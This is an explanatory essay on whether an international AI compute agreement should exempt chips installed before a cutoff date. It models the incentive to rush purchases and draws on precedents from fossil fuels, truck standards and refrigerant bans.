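# Exempting installed AI chips from an international agreement, and the rush to build before the cutoff date

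## What it means to exempt chips already installed

An international agreement to limit computing for artificial intelligence would have to settle what happens to the hardware that companies and governments already own. One option is an exemption, which lawyers also call grandfathering. Hardware installed before a cutoff date would stay free of limits that apply to hardware installed later. No such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted texts for one. An exemption is attractive because it would require little of the chips' current owners, but it would also give anyone who expects the cutoff a reason to install more chips before then. How strong that reason is depends on what the old chips are exempt from and on when the cutoff falls relative to the agreement's other dates.

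### Chips, clusters and capacity

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) like those Nvidia sells to data centres, though Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so operators network hundreds or thousands of them into a cluster that can work on a single task.

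AI computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, because an old chip may do only a fraction of a new one's work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. The paper, a draft treaty with commentary, was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second counts as roughly two H100-equivalents, and a cluster's capacity is the total for its chips. The draft's controls begin above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would trigger them. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which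 Scher and colleagues think matter less than processing speed. They still add a separate memory threshold for clusters, to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small clusters.

An agreement would limit hardware, even though the worry is about what AI systems can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore use the number of operations spent on training as a stand-in. Those operations need chips, which inspectors can find and count. Very few firms make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in making AI chips have one to three companies, while each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide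 and that intelligence services could probably locate one of 10,000, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic rate, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, the point above which their draft forbids a training run altogether. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would take about 28 hours, ignoring the losses that come with spreading work over so many chips. An exemption that covered even one mid-sized data centre, and left its use unchecked, would therefore make possible the training runs that the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, which is why their draft also restricts research. Without such restrictions, a fixed stock of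 exempt chips could do in its third year what would have required nine times as many chips in its first.

### What an exemption can free a chip from

The broadest exemption leaves already installed chips entirely outside the agreement. Their owners need not report them, admit inspectors or observe any cap on use. The exempt stock shrinks as chips fail or become too costly to run, so in theory the problem of unregulated chips goes away over time.

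An agreement can instead impose lighter duties on old chips. Owners might have to declare them and accept inspections but be exempt from the licences, fees or technical standards that apply to new chips. The case for this is strongest when old chips cannot comply with the full rules. For example, an agreement might require every chip to have tamper-resistant circuits that report how its owner uses it. Current chips have only limited security mechanisms. Scher and colleagues estimate that developing good ones would take two to five years, and that retrofitting chips whose location inspectors already know would take perhaps another one to two. Until then, the parties would have to switch the old chips off or monitor them in some cruder way.

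A quota based on past holdings applies to the party, not to individual chips. Each party may hold as much capacity as it held at a stated time, the baseline, and may replace old chips with new ones up to that ceiling. The SALT I agreement of 1972 similarly froze the number of American and Soviet strategic ballistic missile launchers. Under full freedom, an extra chip bought in time stays exempt for as long as it runs, whereas under a quota it raises the owner's ceiling for as long as the agreement lasts. A quota therefore rewards early buying more, unless the baseline is safely in the past.

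An agreement can also exempt installed chips without an explicit clause. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states without certified regulation of advanced AI could not import advanced chips. A rule on imports does not cover chips a state has already installed, unless the drafters add a provision that does.

### The order of dates

Agreements come about in stages, and chip owners can respond at each one. The table shows the usual sequence, with the cutoff date in one of several possible places.

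| Date | What happens | Room for a rush |
|---|---|---|
| First public signal | A speech, leak or published draft makes a limit look possible | Opens, mainly for well-informed buyers |
| Announcement | Governments say that they will negotiate a limit, or publish its terms | Widest, since every buyer now knows |
| Cutoff date | Last day on which a chip can qualify as installed | Closes for honest buyers |
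| Signature | Governments sign the text | Only through false claims of earlier installation |
| Entry into force | The agreement becomes binding | The same |
| Compliance | Owners must have met their duties | Ends once inspectors have settled the claims |

The rush happens between the first public signal and the cutoff date. Drafters can shorten this period by setting the cutoff earlier, at the announcement or even before the first signal. They can also lengthen it unintentionally by using the natural phrase "chips installed before this agreement enters into force", which allows building to continue through signature and ratification, sometimes for years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on strategic arms in 1991, but it did not enter into force until 1994, and three years is ample time to build data centres. A standstill, meaning a promise not to add to existing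 stocks during talks or ratification, can limit building during this period, but only if the parties can check that everyone keeps it.

### Reasons to exempt, and reasons not to

The strongest reason to exempt installed chips is probably that it makes governments more likely to agree. Scher and colleagues assume that no agreement works without both the United States and China, and they expect other militarily or economically strong states to join only if the terms suit their interests. A government will more easily give up future growth in computing if it doesn't also have to dismantle chips its companies have just paid for. Those companies would object less too, and their opposition could block ratification. Many people and firms also rely on AI services that run on the existing chips and would lose those services if the chips were shut down.

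Exempting installed chips also avoids the cost of compensating their owners. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and Scher and colleagues mention this route for bringing American chips under central control. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the chips in a single data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $3 billion, excluding the building, though used chips would sell for less. An exemption also avoids disputes over property rights and over how far a law may apply retroactively to purchases that were legal at the time. These are reasons to leave chips with their owners, but not to exempt them from being counted and inspected. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership, with monitors present.

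Exempting installed chips would preserve some of the danger that the agreement is meant to reduce. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so old chips would still matter even if new production soon dwarfed them, though some people think otherwise. Chips left in place also shorten the time a government would need to break the agreement and race ahead, whereas rebuilding from nothing might take a decade or more. (This last point counts against leaving any chips in existence, a risk that Scher and colleagues accept to keep their plan politically viable.) An exemption is also unfair to latecomers, because it locks in the lead of whoever bought most. It also gives people a reason to buy more, because exempt chips will become more valuable if new ones become scarce. The stock that the parties meant to tolerate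 therefore grows while they are still negotiating over it.

### One draft, two treatments

Drafters can set different rules for different things that already exist on the cutoff date. Scher and colleagues, for example, partly exempt existing models but not existing chips.

The draft agreement lets people go on using AI models trained before entry into force, including those whose training exceeded the new ceiling of 10^24 operations, of which there were between 50 and 100 as of mid-2025. It does so because developers have published the parameters of many such models for anyone to download, and inspectors cannot recall them. Large modifications need many chips, so the parties can enforce a limit on them. The draft therefore keeps a lighter duty on old models, capping any further training at 10^23 operations, a tenth of what it allows for training a new model.

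The agreement would not exempt chips already installed. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and register it. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the same facilities, so a chip bought the week before the agreement takes effect would end up being monitored in the same way as one bought the week after.

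A chip buyer gains little from being early, since the draft sets no ceiling on how many monitored chips a party may own and presumes approval for sales between parties. But the draft also halts production at any factory where monitoring is not yet possible, so buyers who feared a long halt would want their chips beforehand. Model developers have more reason to hurry. The draft exempts models trained before it enters into force, so a company that expected the agreement could complete one last oversized training run and keep the result. This is the same rush to build before a cutoff, with models instead of chips, though Scher and colleagues do not dwell on it.

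### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments have begun to discuss AI risks at the highest level, but not yet chips or how much computing anyone may own. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's December 1 column, *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), found few results from the meeting. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account had one line on the subject, about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders did not want AI to act autonomously in major military actions.

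Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported his refusal in September. It also reported that the executive who had proposed slowing down conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. The industry is split, with leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urging a slowdown and the heads of Nvidia and Meta opposing one (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

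The United Nations has supplied the only timetable. On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for what Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) called "common baselines for frontier AI systems". He seems to have meant shared minimum standards rather than a measured stock of chips. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

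The text that comes closest to covering hardware is the Pax Silica declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November to protect AI supply chains. It creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. In the sequence of dates above, a limit on chips has therefore reached the first public signal at most. A published draft and a UN appeal suggest it has reached that stage, while the American president's refusal suggests it has not. No government has announced a cap on installed chips, and buyers have no cutoff date to beat.

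## Predicting whether owners will build early

Chip buyers might rush to build before a cutoff date, or they might decide that the expected limit makes chips a bad investment. Economists have studied the same question for fossil fuels, whose owners know that climate policy may one day shrink their market. Theory gives those owners one reason to speed up and another to slow down, and the evidence is split. Most of the evidence also concerns property that the coming limit would not exempt, so it is less useful for predicting how owners would respond to an exemption.

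### The green paradox

In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policy could make global warming worse. Governments were trying to reduce demand for fossil fuels and had given little thought to the people who own the deposits. If those owners expected policy to tighten and lower their future prices, Sinn wrote, they would "extract their stocks more rapidly" (quoted in van der Werf and Di Maria's 2011 survey, *Unintended Detrimental Effects of Environmental Policy*). Sinn used the term "green paradox" for this effect, in which announcing a future limit on fossil fuels makes owners extract them faster now.

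The reasoning goes back to a rule that Harold Hotelling published in 1931. Suppose oil costs nothing to extract and sells for $60 a barrel, and the interest rate is 3%. An owner who sells a barrel today and invests the money has $61.80 in a year. If next year's price looks likely to be higher than that, the owner earns more by leaving the barrel in the ground, and if lower, by selling now. When every owner makes this comparison, the price has to rise at about the rate of interest, because otherwise they would all want to sell now or all want to wait. *Global Warming and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg and Withagen, 2015) explains the rule as requiring that keeping oil in the ground earn the same return as extracting and selling it.

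If a government announces a cap on oil use starting in 2050, owners will be unable to sell some of the oil they had planned to sell after that date. They will try to sell it sooner, which lowers today's price. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) gives an example with a 3% discount rate and a cap 83% below the starting level. Without the cap, consumption would not have fallen to that level until 2110, so owners move the oil they would have sold above the cap between 2050 and 2110 to earlier dates. A carbon tax can have the same effect if it rises faster than the rate of interest. If it rises exactly at the rate of interest, its present value is the same whenever the owner sells, so in the simplest model the timing of sales doesn't change.

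The economist Reyer Gerlagh later separated a weak version of the claim, in which emissions rise in the short run, from a strong version, in which the present value of the total damage from warming also rises. The weak version can hold without the strong one. Extraction usually gets more expensive as the easy deposits run out, so a limit may leave the most expensive oil in the ground for good, and the damage this avoids can outweigh the damage from the early burst. For chips, the weak version would be a burst of installation before the cutoff. The strong version would be a burst so large that the agreement did more harm than good, which seems much less likely unless the limit failed soon afterwards.

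*An Introduction to the Green Paradox* (Jensen, Mohlin and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the theory and the evidence and concluded that realistic complications mostly weaken the case for worrying about the paradox. One complication it considered was how much extra oil anyone can extract at short notice.

### The divestment effect

In *The End of Oil*, Kellogg (2024) bases a model of the world oil market on the fact that someone must pay for a well before it can produce oil. A well costs a great deal up front, then produces at almost no extra cost, at a rate that the owner can't raise and that declines each year. Owners keep drilling until the cost of one more well equals θ − μ, where θ is the value of everything the new well will produce and μ is the value of keeping the undrilled oil for later.

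An expected fall in demand reduces both μ and θ. When μ falls, owners have less reason to save the oil, so they drill more now, which is the green paradox. When θ falls, a new well earns less over its life, so owners drill less now. This is the divestment effect (Kellogg calls it disinvestment). Whether owners drill more or less overall depends on which value falls further.

Kellogg simulates a decline in oil demand to zero over 75 years. Total extraction from 2023 onward is 27.1% lower than if demand had not declined. Much of that reduction would happen even if the decline surprised producers at every step, so Kellogg also runs the model with producers who never anticipate it. Foresight cuts extraction by a further 4.8%. It raises extraction, as the green paradox predicts, only under rather special assumptions. The increase is 2.3% if wells pay off immediately, and 11.0% if all producers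 also discount the future at only 3% a year.

Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, find the same contrast between two standard models. In the model with long-lived equipment, a 25% carbon tax announced five years ahead makes firms cut investment at once. Output then shrinks as the equipment wears out, and prices rise until the tax begins. In the model with a fixed stock of oil and no equipment, an announced tax makes extraction jump and prices fall.

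### Is a chip a deposit or a well?

An AI chip differs from an oil deposit because its owner has no stored computing to sell off before the limit arrives. Running the chip today uses up none of the computing it could do in 2030, and an hour it spends idle can't be recovered. An unused chip also loses value as better ones come out, whereas oil in the ground keeps. The closest equivalent to an oil deposit is a manufacturer's unsold inventory. A chipmaker that expected to lose its customers in two years would want to sell its inventory before then, perhaps at a discount, which would add a small green paradox effect from the supply side.

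In most respects a chip is like an oil well. The owner pays up front, recovers the money over several years, and can't get more out of it than its capacity allows. How quickly the money comes back matters a good deal. In Kellogg's model, output from shale wells falls by 30% a year, against 8% for other wells. Shale drillers therefore recover most of their money before conditions worsen, and neither the green paradox nor the divestment effect matters much for shale oil in the model. Chips are probably closer to shale, because newer models soon overtake them. A limit expected in five years would barely deter a company from buying chips that pay for themselves in two, but it might well deter the same company from constructing a building and a power connection meant to last twenty.

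### What the exemption changes

Without an exemption, an expected limit discourages people from buying chips, because they may have to switch the chips off or hand them over for monitoring before the chips have earned back their price. This effect may be weak if the limit is far off. With an exemption, an expected limit can instead encourage people to buy chips before the cutoff date.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, makes an argument that applies to any reform people can see coming. Landowners will build too much in the path of a possible highway if they know the state will pay for whatever stands there. People likewise build too much on flood plains if the government covers their losses. When a government may ban a harmful product, fear of the ban makes firms produce less of it, which Kaplow thinks is desirable. Promises of compensation, delay and grandfathering all remove that fear,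 to a first approximation, because each spares the investor some of the loss.

Kaplow adds in a footnote that grandfathering can do more than cover a loss. If a ban applies only to new manufacturers, the existing ones gain because no new competitors can enter the market. Owners of exempted chips would gain in the same way, so an exemption could leave them better off than a government buyback of stranded chips at cost, which would only return them to where they started.

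Investors seem to price in relief from a law well before it passes. The economist Kyle Meng estimated that the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions, would have cut the value of listed firms by $150 billion. Sectors entitled to free emission allowances under the bill had higher stock returns than other sectors. But this is evidence about share prices, and the firms may not have bought any extra equipment.

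### A rule for buying early

Take an owner who plans to buy a chip some time after the likely cutoff and wonders whether to buy it before. Buying early pays when

q[eS − (1 − e)L] > k

where q is the chance that an agreement comes about and e is the chance that the chip will be exempt if it does. S is the scarcity value, meaning how much more than its purchase price the exempt chip ends up being worth. L is what the owner loses if the chip turns out not to be exempt. The cost of buying sooner than planned is k, and the owner pays it whatever happens. It covers interest on the money, the better or cheaper chip that waiting would have bought, and any months the hardware spends in a crate waiting for electricity.

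Suppose that a chip costs 100, that q is 0.3, S is 100, L is 60 and k is 20. These numbers are illustrative and rest on no data. An L of 60 means that the owner recovers 40 through use or resale before the chip becomes worthless. If the exemption is certain (e = 1), buying early brings an expected 30 for a cost of 20, so the owner buys. If there is no exemption (e = 0), the owner expects to lose 18 on top of the 20, and waits. Setting the two sides equal gives

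e = (k/q + L) / (S + L) = (66.7 + 60) / 160 ≈ 0.79

so the rush stops once owners put the chance of exemption below about 79%. Changing one number at a time moves this threshold as follows.

| Assumption changed | Buying early pays when e is above |
|---|---|
| None (q = 0.3, S = 100, L = 60, k = 20) | 0.79 |
| Agreement less likely, q = 0.2 | Never (breaks even at 1) |
| Agreement more likely, q = 0.5 | 0.63 |
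| Agreement nearly certain, q = 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Lower scarcity value, S = 50 | Never |
| Higher scarcity value, S = 200 | 0.49 |
| Small loss if not exempt, L = 20 | 0.72 |
| Large loss if not exempt, L = 90 | 0.82 |
| Cheaper to buy early, k = 10 | 0.58 |
| Free to buy early, k = 0 | 0.38 |

Raising the loss L from 20 to 90 moves the threshold only from 0.72 to 0.82, so drafters gain little by threatening to treat non-exempt chips harshly if everyone expects an exemption anyway. The scarcity value S matters much more. If the terms of the exemption kept S below 67 and the other numbers held, nobody would rush to build, even with a guaranteed exemption.

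Signs of progress in the talks make early buying more attractive when e is above 0.38, because the bracket in the formula is then positive, and less attractive when e is below 0.38. The rule also predicts no rush while q is under 0.2, however generous the exemption. No government has yet proposed a cap on installed chips, so q is probably below 0.2 for any date near enough to plan around, in which case today's heavy spending on chips must have other causes.

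Applying the rule to a real draft requires estimates of its inputs. The text of the exemption is the best guide to e, and forecasts or betting markets can supply q. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, e is zero if buyers believe the text, and L is modest because owners could keep using their chips under monitoring.

S falls as the rush proceeds, because each extra exempt chip makes the chips less scarce. If the exemption is certain and the other numbers don't change, buying stops once S has dropped from 100 to about 67. But e may rise during the rush, because more chips mean more owners with money at stake, and those owners will lobby for the exemption they were counting on.

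### What happened with coal and oil

The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act make a good natural experiment because they came with a long delay. They capped sulphur dioxide emissions from a group of older coal-fired power plants starting in January 1995, and from nearly all the others starting in 2000. In *Going Full Circle*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2013) summarise their own study of what the older plants did between the law's passage and the 1995 cap. They compared these plants with newer ones that couldn't take much advantage of cheap coal because earlier rules already restricted them. Their data covered the price, quantity and quality of the coal each plant bought between 1986 and 1994.

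Coal prices fell after the announcement, and high-sulphur coal fell most, as the green paradox predicts. But the older plants as a group showed no measurable increase in coal use, and they bought cleaner coal as they prepared for the cap. Di Maria and colleagues suggest that the plants had little room to respond. Long-term contracts fixed much of their supply, most coal plants already ran at above 80% of capacity, and about four years was too short to build a new plant and profit from it. One group of plants, which bought a large share of its coal on the spot market, did burn more. Chip buyers could face similar constraints, since they need factory output, buildings and power before they can act on any incentive to build early.

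The study is not direct evidence about exempt capital, because burning more coal in 1993 did not give a plant the right to burn more in 1995. It does show that an exemption can be withdrawn, because the 1990 law ended older plants' exemption from the rules that applied to newer ones. Buyers who think a chip exemption might end too will put a lower value on S.

Norman and Schlenker tested the green paradox on oil. They used prices from a market where traders bet on whether Waxman-Markey would pass to estimate the bill's chances each day in 2009 and 2010, and compared these estimates with the price of oil for future delivery. On days when the bill's chances rose, oil prices fell, and they fell more for later delivery dates. The link was stronger on days of big political news, mostly from committee meetings scheduled well in advance, so lower oil prices were probably not raising the bill's chances.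 Norman and Schlenker calculate from these price movements that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by 2%.

The bill never became law, so nobody observed that 2%. The price falls could also have another explanation. Kellogg relays the economist Derek Lemoine's point that oil would also get cheaper if its customers stopped investing in machines that burn it, which would be a divestment effect on the customers' side. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) found that coal futures rose when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in 2010, apparently because people changed how much coal they were storing. Norman and Schlenker think the episode is hard to interpret for fuel prices because BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding in the same week.

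Bogmans and colleagues found evidence of the opposite in a study of oil and gas investment. They measured each firm's exposure to climate policy by how often phrases such as "carbon tax" came up in its earnings calls. The study covered up to 117 listed firms, which together produce about 40% of the world's oil. A typical increase in exposure was associated with about 3% less investment. Added up across firms, this amounts to a 6.5% fall in oil and gas investment between 2015 and 2019. A cruder comparison with other industries before and after the Paris Agreement gives a fall of 22.6%, but they treat this as an upper limit because the American shale boom was depressing oil investment at the same time.

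Even the 6.5% figure is disputable. More than 80% of the sample firms were European or North American, few were from the Middle East, and Kellogg notes that another study of the Paris Agreement reached the opposite conclusion about investment. A more important limitation is that no oil company could escape future climate policy by drilling before a certain date, so all of this evidence is about the case in which e is zero. The investment data and Kellogg's model make it plausible that an agreement without an exemption would slightly reduce chip buying in advance, but they can't show what owners do when early investment earns an exemption.

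### What happened with trucks

American rules on truck engines are a much closer comparison. They apply only to new trucks, so a truck bought the month before a standard takes effect stays legal for the rest of its life. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017) studied the 2007 standard, which the government finalized in 2001. In terms of the rule above, q and e were both close to 1, and early buying depended on whether S was larger than k.

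S was modest. The Environmental Protection Agency expected the standard to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Industry analysts expected a surcharge of $7,000 to $10,000, on vehicles that could cost well over $100,000. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins analyzed monthly sales from 1991 to 2015, controlling for oil prices and economic growth. They found that S was still enough to lead buyers to purchase several thousand extra trucks in each of the months before the standard began, and that sales fell short by about the same amount in the months afterwards.

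In their theory, a surprise standard would give a windfall to anyone who happened to own a recent truck, because fewer new trucks would come in and freight rates would rise. When firms expect the standard, they buy trucks early to get a share of that windfall. The extra trucks push freight rates down, and firms keep buying until the losses from the glut cancel the expected windfall. A bigger expected price rise therefore produces a bigger rush.

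Other studies of trucks give mixed results. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production of heavy trucks in the United States and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier engine standard. The consultancy ERM (2022) looked at manufacturing employment around four engine rules, including those of 2004 and 2007, and found no sign of a rush. These findings may well be compatible, because factories can fill a few months of extra orders with overtime. Together they suggest that the rush was too brief to change how many people the truck makers employed.

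Truck purchases are a poor guide to what would happen to chips after the cutoff. A haulier who missed the 2007 deadline could still buy a cleaner truck at a somewhat higher price. Early purchases therefore replaced later ones, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins could not distinguish the net effect on sales from zero. If an agreement caps the number of chips, most later purchases would be impossible, so nearly every chip installed in the rush would be a net addition. Bans on refrigerants and controls on chip exports also restrict quantities, so they are better guides to the net effect of a rush to install chips.

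The evidence from exempt power plants is more about what happens after the cutoff than before it. The same paper cites research on an American programme called New Source Review, which sets stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and on similar rules for cars. The research found that owners kept their old equipment running for longer. In some cases, pollution from the ageing equipment could outweigh the pollution the new standard prevented. If chip owners do the same, the exempt stock would shrink more slowly than the normal life of a chip suggests, and each exempt chip would be worth more from the start because it would be used for longer.

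### What states want beyond profit

So far the owner has been a company, which cares about its rivals' chips mainly because they affect the price of computing. A government may also care about having more chips than its rivals for its own sake. If the agreement stops everyone from adding chips, whoever has the larger exempt stock on the cutoff date gets a lasting lead. Replacing S with S + R, where R is the value a government puts on being ahead, adds this lead to the rule. With R at 50 and everything else as before, the threshold drops from 0.79 to 0.60. A government might therefore sponsor a rush even when the exemption is too doubtful for any private buyer to build early.

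Building early gives a state a lead only if its rival doesn't do the same, so each government has to guess what the other will do. Suppose that two states can each add a large cluster before the cutoff, that an agreement is sure to follow, and that the cluster costs 20 more than it will earn. Before counting that cost, a state gains 50 if it alone builds and loses 50 if only its rival does. If both build or neither does, the balance between them doesn't change. Each state is then better off building, whatever the other does. If the rival waits, building brings a net gain of 30, while waiting brings nothing. If the rival builds, building too reduces the loss from 50 to 20. So both build, and each ends up 20 worse off than if neither had.

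The numbers could easily be different. Suppose a lead is worth only 10, while falling behind is still a loss of 50, as might be true for governments that mostly fear being dominated. A state that is confident its rival will wait would then prefer to wait too. But it will build if it thinks the chance that its rival is building is more than one in four, so suspicion alone can start the rush. In this case, letting each side see that the other is waiting would help a great deal. That would not be enough in the earlier example, where each state would want to build even if it knew the other had stopped, and only a penalty would restrain them. President Trump's insistence on staying ahead of China suggests that the United States values a lead highly, though politicians' public statements are weak evidence of what they would accept in a negotiation.

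Governments can also afford to buy earlier than companies. Kellogg assumes that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates discount the future at 3% a year and all other oil producers at 9%, because those three states can borrow so easily. They are also the only producers in the model for which the green paradox is important. Cheap capital lowers k for a chip buyer, and a government can lower it further by speeding up permits and power connections. A government also has some control over e, because a state whose signature the agreement needs can install the chips first and then make their exemption a condition of signing, while a company can only lobby for an exemption.

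## What buyers did before refrigerant bans

Refrigerant bans, unlike the truck standards, reduce the quantity available to buyers. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard coolants in refrigerators and car air conditioners until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Industry replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so governments later restricted HFCs too. Buyers knew the dates of both restrictions in advance.

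### Limits on supply, none on use

The American ban on CFCs, which took effect on January 1, 1996, applied to "consumption". *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995), a rule the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued eight months earlier, defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports of newly made chemicals in bulk. Refilling a car's air conditioner from an old cylinder did not count. The ban therefore exempted existing goods, and anyone could go on using CFCs that a company had lawfully made or imported before the cutoff date.

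Companies had two to three years' notice that CFC production would end. EPA had first planned to end it by 2000. In November 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved the date up to the end of 1995, and EPA followed with an American rule in December 1993, according to EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*. But companies could not stockpile as much as they liked in those years, because they needed allowances to make or import CFCs, and EPA issued these each year based on a company's past output and imports. A cylinder set aside in 1995 therefore came out of that year's limited supply, and the legal stock could grow only if somebody used less.

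The European Union had no such limit when it phased down HFCs. It adopted its regulation in April 2014, and quotas began on January 1, 2015. The quotas limit how much HFC companies may place on the EU market for the first time, and the ceiling falls by 79% by 2030. They are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), so a gas with a stronger warming effect uses up more quota. For an importer, clearing a shipment through customs counted as placing it on the market. HFCs that cleared customs by December 31, 2014 never needed quota, so quotas did not limit how much importers could bring in before then.

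### The American CFC stockpile

In January 1997, the Associated Press reported that about 80 million cars built before 1994 still used CFC-12, the main car refrigerant. Before the ban, EPA had estimated that stockpiles and recycling would provide enough until 2000, according to Phoenix New Times' *A CFC Primer*. After that, owners would have to convert their air conditioners to another gas.

EPA, the agency in charge, had only a rough idea of how much CFC-12 was left in the stockpile. A report for the agency tried to add up what chemical manufacturers, packagers, retailers and recycling companies were holding, along with illegal imports, but its high estimate for the beginning of 1998 was more than twice its low one (Mahoney 1999, *How much CFC-12 is actually left?*). The report estimated annual demand at 27 million pounds (about 12,000 tonnes), 83% of it for vehicles. Old stock, recycling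 and smuggling were still supplying this sizeable market at least two years after production for domestic use had ended.

Even a good estimate of the total stock would have been a poor guide to when shortages would begin. Shapiro & Associates' *Options for the Management Surplus Ozone Depleting Substances in Canada* (1998) modelled Canada's remaining CFCs separately for cars, refrigerated transport, appliances, shops and large cooling systems. It predicted that car air conditioning might run short as early as mid-1998, while some other sectors had so much that the government would eventually need to arrange its disposal.

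### Smuggling beside the legal stock

CFC smuggling started before the ban. By October 1994 the EPA, the tax authorities and the Customs Service had set up a joint group to investigate it, according to the trade paper ACHR News, and a customs agent in Miami ranked CFCs second only to drugs among goods smuggled through the city. The federal tax on CFCs was then $4.35 a pound, more than twice what they cost to make. Smugglers labelled cylinders of CFCs as propane. Some importers brought CFCs in under a legal permit, shipped the cylinders out filled with sand, and reused the paperwork for another load.

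The ban widened the gap between American and foreign prices. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop production, so in early 1997 CFCs sold for less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and for $13 to $20 on the American black market. Officials told the Associated Press that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds in 1996, while all seizures to date came to 1.5 million pounds.

The later report for EPA gave much lower numbers. It estimated 15 to 30 million pounds for 1994 and 1995 together and about half as much for 1996 and 1997, or roughly 4 to 8 million pounds a year in those last two years. Annual demand was 27 million pounds, so smugglers supplied between a seventh and nearly a third of the market by this estimate, but most of it by the officials' figure. The lower range seems more credible because it came from an attempt to add up the whole market rather than from a press conference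 about indictments, but neither figure is firm.

The exemption probably made smuggling easier to hide. Since it was legal to sell CFC-12 made before 1996, a garage could not tell from the gas itself whether a cylinder was legal. In 1994 an EPA official advised buyers to be suspicious of any price below the tax. Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, complained in 1997 that cheap illegal supplies were delaying the switch to other coolants.

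### Europe's rush of 2014

The European record is far better, because companies had to report how much they produced, imported and exported every year. The European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015) covers the last year without quotas, and its *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2015* (2016) covers the first year with them. "Bulk" means gas in containers, not gas already inside a refrigerator or air conditioner. The last 2015 figure for gas placed on the market comes from Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%*.

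| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk HFC imports, tonnes | 65,301 | 122,781 | 71,038 |
| Bulk HFC imports, million tonnes CO2e | 136.4 | 260.9 | 148.4 |
| Bulk HFCs placed on the EU market, million tonnes CO2e | 169.6 | 272.4 | 168 |
| HFC production in the EU, tonnes | 36,717 | 31,050 | 32,339 |
| Companies reporting bulk imports of any fluorinated gas | 114 | 195 | 317 |

Imports rose by about 90% in a single year, and the amount placed on the market rose by 61%. Imports then fell by about 40%. They had not reached 70,000 tonnes in any of the seven years before 2014.

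Part of the increase replaced falling European production, and some was re-exported. Allowing for both, roughly 47,000 tonnes more than in 2013 stayed in Europe. The agency's measure of supply, which excludes gas that importers and producers still held at the end of the year, also rose by about 39,000 tonnes. Distributors and the firms that fill and repair cooling equipment must therefore have held much of the stockpile. Nearly all of the increase was refrigerant, and the agency thought buyers had probably stored the extra gas instead of using it.

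Newcomers among the importers had a particular reason to hurry. The regulation gave them only small quotas, so 2014 was their last chance to import on a large scale. A limit on chips that let each party keep only what it already had could have the same effect on companies and countries that own few chips.

### Better reporting or more gas?

The number of companies reporting to the agency tripled in 2014, from 154 to 468, so some of the apparent increase might have been gas that importers had previously failed to report. The agency suggested that the new quotas had alerted some importers to their duty to report. Cooling Post's *EC must act over HFC "stockpile"* reported that the European Fluorocarbons Technical Committee, an industry group, had the same suspicion and wanted sanctions for importers who had broken the old rules.

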